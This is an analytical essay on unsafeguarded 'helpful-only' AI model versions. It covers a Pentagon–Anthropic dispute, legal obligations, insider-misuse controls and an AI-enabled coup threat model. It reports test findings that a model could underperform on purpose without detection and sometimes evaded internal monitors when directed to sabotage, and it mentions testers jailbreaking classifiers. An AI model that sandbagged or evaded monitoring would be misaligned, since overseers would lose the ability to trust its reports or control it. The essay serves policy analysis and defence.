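Galligan wrote his essay in the week of the ultimatum. He grants that the Pentagon had a real problem, which he calls a reliability failure, because a model might refuse or hesitate just when a commander needs it. But he thinks making an exception would do more harm than the problem itself. Once Anthropic makes an exception for one customer, others can copy it, steal it or demand the same, and everyone will know that the company's limits are negotiable.

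Lee and colleagues make a similar argument from the history of the Clipper chip, the 2016 order to Apple, and Claude. They conclude that changing a product's safety design for one powerful user creates weaknesses that affect all users.

That conclusion would hold if Anthropic put a military override into the weights that everybody uses, but nobody in this dispute proposed that. A separate version for the Department would leave other customers' copies unchanged. A thief might steal that version, but this would add little to the existing risk from theft of the ordinary weights unless the Department had paid for special training or its contractors guarded the version badly.

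Galligan's point about further demands is stronger, because it doesn't depend on where the exception is or how well anyone guards it. An official in another country could reasonably ask why Washington gets a model their government can't have. But Anthropic had already made exceptions. Almost a year before the ultimatum, it had a special model, Claude Gov, with looser terms for national security customers. If one exception proved that every limit was negotiable, Anthropic's limits would have been negotiable since at least March 2025, yet the company still refused in 2026.

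Neither Galligan nor Lee and colleagues name another government that demanded the same treatment after Claude Gov appeared. This is weak evidence that none did, because governments can make such demands in secret, as Britain did with its notice to Apple.

### What already exists

A simpler objection is that the exception already existed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the ultimatum, and its system card describes testing several helpful-only versions of the model during training. If the existence of a version without refusals is enough to give governments something to demand, they could already have demanded one.

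The reply is that a version made for testing isn't ready for a military to use. Anthropic makes helpful-only versions for measurement, and suspects they can be less reliable than the released models. A military would want a model it had tested on its own tasks and approved for its own networks. It would also want a replacement whenever a better model came out. Anthropic can't update a model after delivering it, so it would have to train, test and deliver another unsafeguarded version each time.

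That work would spread the model much more widely than testing does, because more engineers would handle it and the Department's cloud suppliers and contractors would run it on their own machines. Susan Landau's warning about the San Bernardino order, that doing something dangerous once is very different from making it routine, applies here.

The developer could therefore quickly obey an order to hand over the existing test version, but that version might not give the military what it wanted. A maintained product would meet more of the military's needs, but supplying it would create many unsafeguarded copies that don't exist today.

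Governments can also get less restricted models more easily by asking for them. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Anthropic gave government partners access to this restricted model by agreement. A government that can get most of what it wants as a trusted customer has little need for a legal order.

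### Who decides what is lawful?

The democratic objection to Anthropic's position is that voters choose the government, which answers to Congress and the courts, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. This objection doesn't depend on technology. Thayer (2026) makes it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that the military can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

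This is a good reason for the Department to avoid depending on a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but a weaker reason to force that supplier to change them. Amodei agreed that the Department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin's ruling leaves the Department free to switch. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed.

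The case for compulsion would be stronger if only one company had a model the country badly needed and Congress had clearly authorised the order. Democracies have long forced companies to help with wiretaps and wartime production, and few people think every such order is illegitimate.

Galligan replies that "lawful" is a poor limit, since officials often act on legal theories that courts later reject. In this dispute, for example, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and presented the order as final and effective immediately. The government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute authorised it.

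The Internet Governance Project criticises both sides. It thinks that limits built into a model are too crude for the variety of real situations, and that the Department was right to worry that such a limit might stop it from doing something necessary. It also thinks that Anthropic was right not to give the Department a free hand, because people who use AI under vague rules gradually stop exercising their own judgement. It recommends legislation, partly because a company that draws a line on its own can lose the business to a competitor that doesn't.

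### Is removing a safeguard compelled speech?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the US Constitution protects developers from being forced to weaken their models. EFF says that building and running a language model involves many expressive choices, so forcing a company to rewrite its code without guardrails forces it to express something different. The idea has support across political lines, as the libertarian Cato Institute joined EFF in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

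The courts have not tested the argument that a model's refusals are a form of speech. Judge Lin decided for Anthropic because the government had punished it for criticising the Department in public, which would have been unlawful whatever the company sold. The Washington judges held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term rather than for its views.

EFF's argument would also be harder to make about a model that already exists. A company ordered to retrain Claude could say that the government was telling it what to write. If the company had already made a helpful-only version for its own reasons, it might still object to being forced to hand that version over, but it couldn't say that the government had made it rewrite anything.

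### Would it help not to have one?

The Defense Production Act raises a similar issue. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders have long let a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, unless the department directs otherwise. A helpful-only version kept purely for testing seems to fit that description, but a restricted configuration sold to vetted customers does not. The rules also let a supplier reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two exclusions were such terms. How a court would apply these rules to an AI model is uncertain.

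Legally, having an unsafeguarded version probably makes it somewhat harder for a developer to refuse a government, and selling one makes it harder still. In its 2016 dispute with the FBI, Apple benefited from being able to say that the software the FBI wanted did not exist.

In practice, a developer without an unsafeguarded version is not much better able to refuse a government. After Apple changed its encryption in 2014, even Apple could not get the data on a locked phone with a long passcode. An AI developer can't put itself in the same position while it holds the weights, because it can train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss with little difficulty. A developer that had deleted every unsafeguarded version could probably make another far sooner than a court could decide whether it had to.

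The government might not need the developer's help or consent. It could take the model's weights and retrain them itself if it had the expertise. The Justice Department similarly raised the possibility of taking Apple's source code and signing key.

Lacking a capability helps a developer refuse a government only if the capability would be hard to add. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training text might help, since adding it back thoroughly could take a lot of data and work. Anthropic could not have used this approach in 2026, because sorting through personal data and choosing targets both rely on general abilities that make Claude useful to every other customer.

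A developer that gave up helpful-only versions would also lose its best way of measuring what its model can do. Anthropic had such versions in February 2026 and refused the Department anyway. It lost military business as a result. A court order limited the damage, even though Anthropic had versions the government could have demanded.

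## Who inside a developer can use unsafeguarded versions, and what limits them?

A developer that keeps a helpful-only version of its model has to decide which of its own people can use it. An employee or executive with access can misuse that version even if it is never released or stolen.

No developer appears to have publicly reported serious harm from this kind of misuse. The closest parallel is the case of Peter Williams, the manager who sold his employer's hacking tools for about three years. It shows that a trusted person can misuse a secret capability for years.

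### Leaders and "AI-Enabled Coups"

Employees at least have managers and a security team watching them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry more about the people at the top. Their argument, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, runs roughly as follows:

1. Seizing power illegally has always taken the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to obey orders and officials have to keep the government running, and they can refuse.
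2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do much of this work, so a small group would need far fewer willing people.
3. The leaders of an AI company would have the most capable systems before anyone else. If those systems also took over AI research, the company might pull far ahead of its rivals.
4. The leaders could then use a huge number of AI workers to plan, hack, persuade people and design weapons, while everyone else had nothing comparable.
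5. If the systems did whatever the leaders asked, nobody involved would be in a position to refuse.

The first step is historically sound. For example, a coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991 after soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A helpful-only version matters for the last step because it probably wouldn't refuse to help with a coup, as an ordinary model might.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers make and enforce rules against such misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties to particular people, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no single group has exclusive access.

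One objection is that no current model could replace an army or a civil service. Some of the abilities in the fourth step do exist. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. But running a ministry requires much more than the ability to hack it, so the argument is mostly about future systems.

The third step is also uncertain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept fairly close to one another, and a rival with a similar model could help a government defend itself. But Davidson and colleagues expect that automated AI research could open a gap quickly. Nobody has seen this happen, so it is hard to say how likely it is.

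A leader who tried this would also have to trust the AI systems, with few people left to check their work. Systems with goals of their own could exploit that. This danger might deter a careful leader, but it would make a reckless leader's attempt even worse for everyone else.

Limits on helpful-only versions constrain a chief executive less than they constrain an employee. The chief executive decides who gets access and, if the company has deleted its helpful-only version, can order another, since removing refusals is easy for anyone who holds the weights. But engineers would have to do the work, and one of them might refuse or tell someone. The limits therefore preserve some of the need for human cooperation, which Davidson and colleagues fear losing. They would stop doing so once AI agents could retrain a model on one person's instructions.

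### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, set out what developers should tell regulators about models they use internally. They separate misbehaviour by the models themselves from insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with a model. For insiders, the guide borrows the three things a detective looks for in a suspect:

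| | What the developer has to judge | Evidence the guide asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Whether an insider with the model's help could do serious harm | Trials of how much the model helps experts compared with public models; scores on biology, chemistry and hacking tests; whether the model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff |
| Motive | Whether anyone inside is inclined to do harm | Background checks for high-risk jobs; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how many people the company has flagged as a concern |
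| Opportunity | Whether an insider could do it undetected | How many people have each kind of access; logging and review; approval by more than one person for sensitive operations; mock attacks by testers who play insiders working with a foreign intelligence service |

Under the guide, developers should argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. They don't have to prove that it is free of risk. A helpful-only version of an old model could easily meet this standard, because downloadable models can do as much.

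An argument based on means is much weaker for the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI themselves describe as a large advance in hacking. Evidence that a model refuses harmful requests from staff also doesn't apply to a helpful-only version, which is meant to comply.

People's motives are hard to measure. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class vetting can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly difficult to catch. Some of the evidence is also ambiguous. A company that has flagged only two employees might have loyal staff, or might be bad at spotting disloyal ones.

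A developer with a strong helpful-only model therefore has to rely mainly on limiting people's opportunity to misuse it. The guide calls for the number of employees and contractors who can use versions with reduced safeguards, which would help outsiders judge that opportunity. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also recommends disclosing how senior those people are, which uses the company forbids, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitoring. Seniority is especially relevant to the concerns in *AI-Enabled Coups*, since twenty executives with access pose a different danger from twenty junior testers.

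Both groups want to keep the sensitive details private. Delaney and colleagues would put all the evidence on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a description of the monitoring would help a malicious employee avoid it. That is reasonable for the monitoring but less so for the number of people with access. The public would learn a lot from knowing whether 30 people or 3,000 can use a helpful-only model, and the figure would be of little use to a spy.

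The guide treats a helpful-only model as a system that needs its own assessment, even when a safeguarded version of the same model is already public. If a change seriously undermines the developer's earlier case for safety, the developer should send regulators a full update within 14 days. If the change undermines only part of that case, the developer should send a shorter update on that part by the same deadline. A developer whose case still holds should report every three months.

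These measures work better against employees than against leaders. A background check won't reveal that a chief executive is now willing to break the law, and the people who watch for suspicious behaviour report to him. The annex at least goes to someone outside the company, although his staff would write it.

### What each limit leaves open

Developers can limit insiders in at least six ways, and each stops some kinds of misuse better than others.

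| Limit | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | The number of people who might turn malicious, and of logins that outsiders might steal | Everyone still on the list, and the leaders who decide who is on it |
| Time-limited approval | Misuse of old access that nobody remembered to cancel | Misuse during the approved period, and false reasons for requesting it |
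| Logging and review | Repeated misuse, and misuse by people who fear getting caught | A single quick act, and anything the reviewers overlook |
| Encrypted storage | Theft of the stored weights by people without the key | People and programs with the key, which the developer needs to run the model |
| Deletion after testing | Theft or misuse after the version has served its purpose | Misuse during the tests, forgotten copies, and the ability to make another |
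| Isolated machines | Copying of the weights, and attacks on outside systems | Anything a user learns from the model and remembers |

The more people who have access to an unsafeguarded version, the more likely it is that at least one will misuse it. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. This rate is invented, but with it the chance of at least one person misusing the version that year is about 2% with 20 people and about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) with 200.

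Requiring two people to approve each use could lower the risk much further. Among the same 20 people, the chance that at least two turn malicious in the same year is about 0.02%. This assumes that the second person checks the request and that the two decide independently. But a busy colleague may approve requests without checking them, and a boss can pressure both people, so the rule is much weaker against leaders than the calculation suggests.

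Time limits work in a similar way. If each of the 20 people needs access for only one month a year, the company has to trust people for a total of 20 months instead of 240. This helps most against someone who acts on impulse or in anger, and less against a patient spy, who can wait for the month when they have access.

Logs help only if they are switched on and somebody acts on them. Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in filtering also went unlogged, and OpenAI let its cyber tests continue after an alert in June.

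Running a model on isolated machines protects better against its use for hacking than for biological weapons. To attack other computers, the model needs a connection to them, or someone has to copy its code off the machine. A person who wants help with a pathogen can simply read the answer on the screen and remember it. For biology, it therefore matters more who can question the model and whether anyone reads the questions.

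If a developer deletes an unsafeguarded version, researchers may later need it to repeat a test or compare it with a newer model. The developer can delete the copy and keep the means of making another, which leaves fewer files to guard. But an insider who can run the training could also make one secretly, so the developer has to control access to its training systems too.

### What OpenAI says it does

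OpenAI has described its precautions for Astra in several announcements, but these are the company's own claims and don't show how well the measures work.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also said automatic monitors would follow every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting, and can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity.

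OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's most advanced training while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI held back its larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28. On September 3, it added that a new model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally.

Most of these measures target theft by outsiders or harmful actions by the model itself, but some would also restrict employees. Encryption stops anyone without the key from using a copied file, and a monitor could flag an attack on an outside system regardless of who ordered it. But OpenAI describes this monitoring as covering agents, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice an employee who only asked a helpful-only version about a virus. The company doesn't say how many people can use Astra without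 safeguards or who approves their access.

In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI also found that the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor overall. That is somewhat reassuring about Astra acting on its own, but not about a malicious employee, who could give the model the same instruction.

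### What Anthropic's security policy leaves out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2, 2025) is more explicit about insiders and divides them into two groups. A "basic" insider has no access to the systems that process the weights. A "sophisticated" insider has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. ASL-3, the security standard for Anthropic's strongest models at the time, covered threats from basic insiders and excluded those from sophisticated ones.

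The exclusion still applied in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Delaney and colleagues quote the company's explanation that stopping such people would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This claim is also self-reported, but it deserves more trust than a claim of strong security would, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness.

Under the 2025 definition, "sophisticated" insiders include an ordinary engineer who can request a day's access to the right machines. The word is misleading because it suggests a trained spy, and Delaney and colleagues give the example of an insider working with a state intelligence service. Time-limited approval makes the engineer less dangerous, but the standard still doesn't guarantee protection against him.

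The definition also left unclear whether insiders included staff at Amazon and Google, which own some of the data centres where Claude runs. One critic of the policy estimated that a broad reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, compared with the 50 to 100 he had expected. However, staff who can reach a machine can't necessarily copy a model from it, because cloud companies design their systems to keep their own staff out of customers' data. People disagree about how well those protections would hold up against someone with unlimited time alone with the hardware.

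Anthropic wrote the standard to prevent theft of the weights. An employee who is allowed to query a helpful-only version and uses the answers for harm hasn't stolen the weights. Preventing that misuse depends on rules about who can use that version and on someone checking what they ask.

### American law on models nobody releases

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Their requirements are substantially identical, according to Delaney and colleagues, and they cover internal use explicitly. A large developer has to:

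- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally
- review whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally"
- report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers storing a model as well as using or releasing it, so it could apply to a helpful-only version that is only stored on a server. The framework required by SB 53 must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders.

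Neither act mentions helpful-only versions. A developer might argue that a version used by a dozen testers doesn't trigger the review because its internal use isn't "extensive". But the general duty to manage risk from internal use applies however limited that use is, and a developer would struggle to justify leaving out the one version that helps with any request.

The bigger weakness is that the acts set no minimum standard for a developer's plan. They require the developer to describe its precautions and follow its own plan, as Delaney and colleagues point out. A company could therefore comply with a framework that let hundreds of people use unsafeguarded models, provided it was honest about what it was doing and assessed the risk.

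SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities. This may be its most useful provision against misuse by leaders, because an engineer improperly ordered to make or hand over an unsafeguarded version could have legal protection for reporting it. The protection covers only staff whose job includes managing critical safety risks, so some people who see the order might not qualify.

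### Europe's code and the dispute over its AI Act

The European Union's Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or test other models, and what security measures protect it.

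The code mentions helpful-only versions mainly as something to share. Its section on monitoring models after release calls for developers to give independent evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. A developer can be exempt if its model is similar to one already judged safe. The code therefore increases the number of people with access, while its security rules call for the developer to control that number.

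It is an open question whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides.

The act arguably covers a developer's internal use of its own AI. It applies to companies "putting into service" an AI system in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that let staff in its Paris office use an unreleased system would seem to fit. The act also applies to companies "placing on the market" a system or model. This requires only supply in the course of a commercial activity, not a sale, and EU product law sometimes treats use within a company's own business as commercial. The European Commission's guidelines include some models used for internal processes among their examples of models placed on the market.

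The case against applying the act to internal use rests on two exceptions. The act excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development work before a system goes on the market or into service. The preamble adds that the duties on general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a company's own model if the model is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and the model doesn't affect people's rights.

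Pistillo concludes that these provisions are compatible. On his reading, internal use could bring a system under the act unless its sole purpose is scientific research, but testing it before internal use begins arguably would not. A helpful-only version used only to measure danger is therefore among the internal systems most likely to fall outside the act. It would be harder to exclude if staff also used it for everyday work.

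The dispute matters less when the model has a public version. A developer's duties for a covered model apply throughout its life, including development before release, so European regulators could probably ask about a helpful-only version of Astra as part of the risk from Astra. The dispute matters much more for a model that a company never intends to sell, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. For such a model, the answer may depend on whether anyone in Europe uses it, and no court has ruled on the question.

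### The people who need access

Removing all access to existing unsafeguarded versions would prevent insiders from misusing them, but it would also stop the work that justifies making them. Delaney and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic gave people a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to help them write virology protocols. Anthropic compared their work with that of people using an older model and people with no AI help. The trial required letting a group of people ask a model dangerous questions that it would answer.

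Outside testers add to the number of people with access, and they can find weaknesses that would help a malicious insider. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security around Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and other ways past the classifiers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

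Giving evaluators this access also creates a security risk. In April, outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models. Each person at an evaluator who gets access adds a login to protect, and the evaluator's security may be worse than the developer's. OpenAI says it will provide recommended security controls to outside partners who run its riskier tests, but it doesn't say whether they have to adopt them.

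A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting testers send requests through named accounts that expire when the tests end. A dishonest tester could then take away answers but not the model, and the developer would have a record of the tester's requests. This arrangement suits most tests of what a model knows, but it suits research into how a model works internally less well, because some of that research requires the weights. It also lets the developer see what its critics are testing, which may make them less independent.

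Most employees don't need a helpful-only version. A safeguarded model helps about as much with ordinary code, so a developer could exclude most of its staff with very little effect on their work. The developer can't easily exclude the people who measure dangerous abilities, train the classifiers or study refusals.

Some programs also use unsafeguarded versions. Anthropic's automated attacker, for instance, is a helpful-only model, and an employee who can choose its targets and instructions may get much of what a direct login would give him. Counting only the people with helpful-only logins would miss such an employee.
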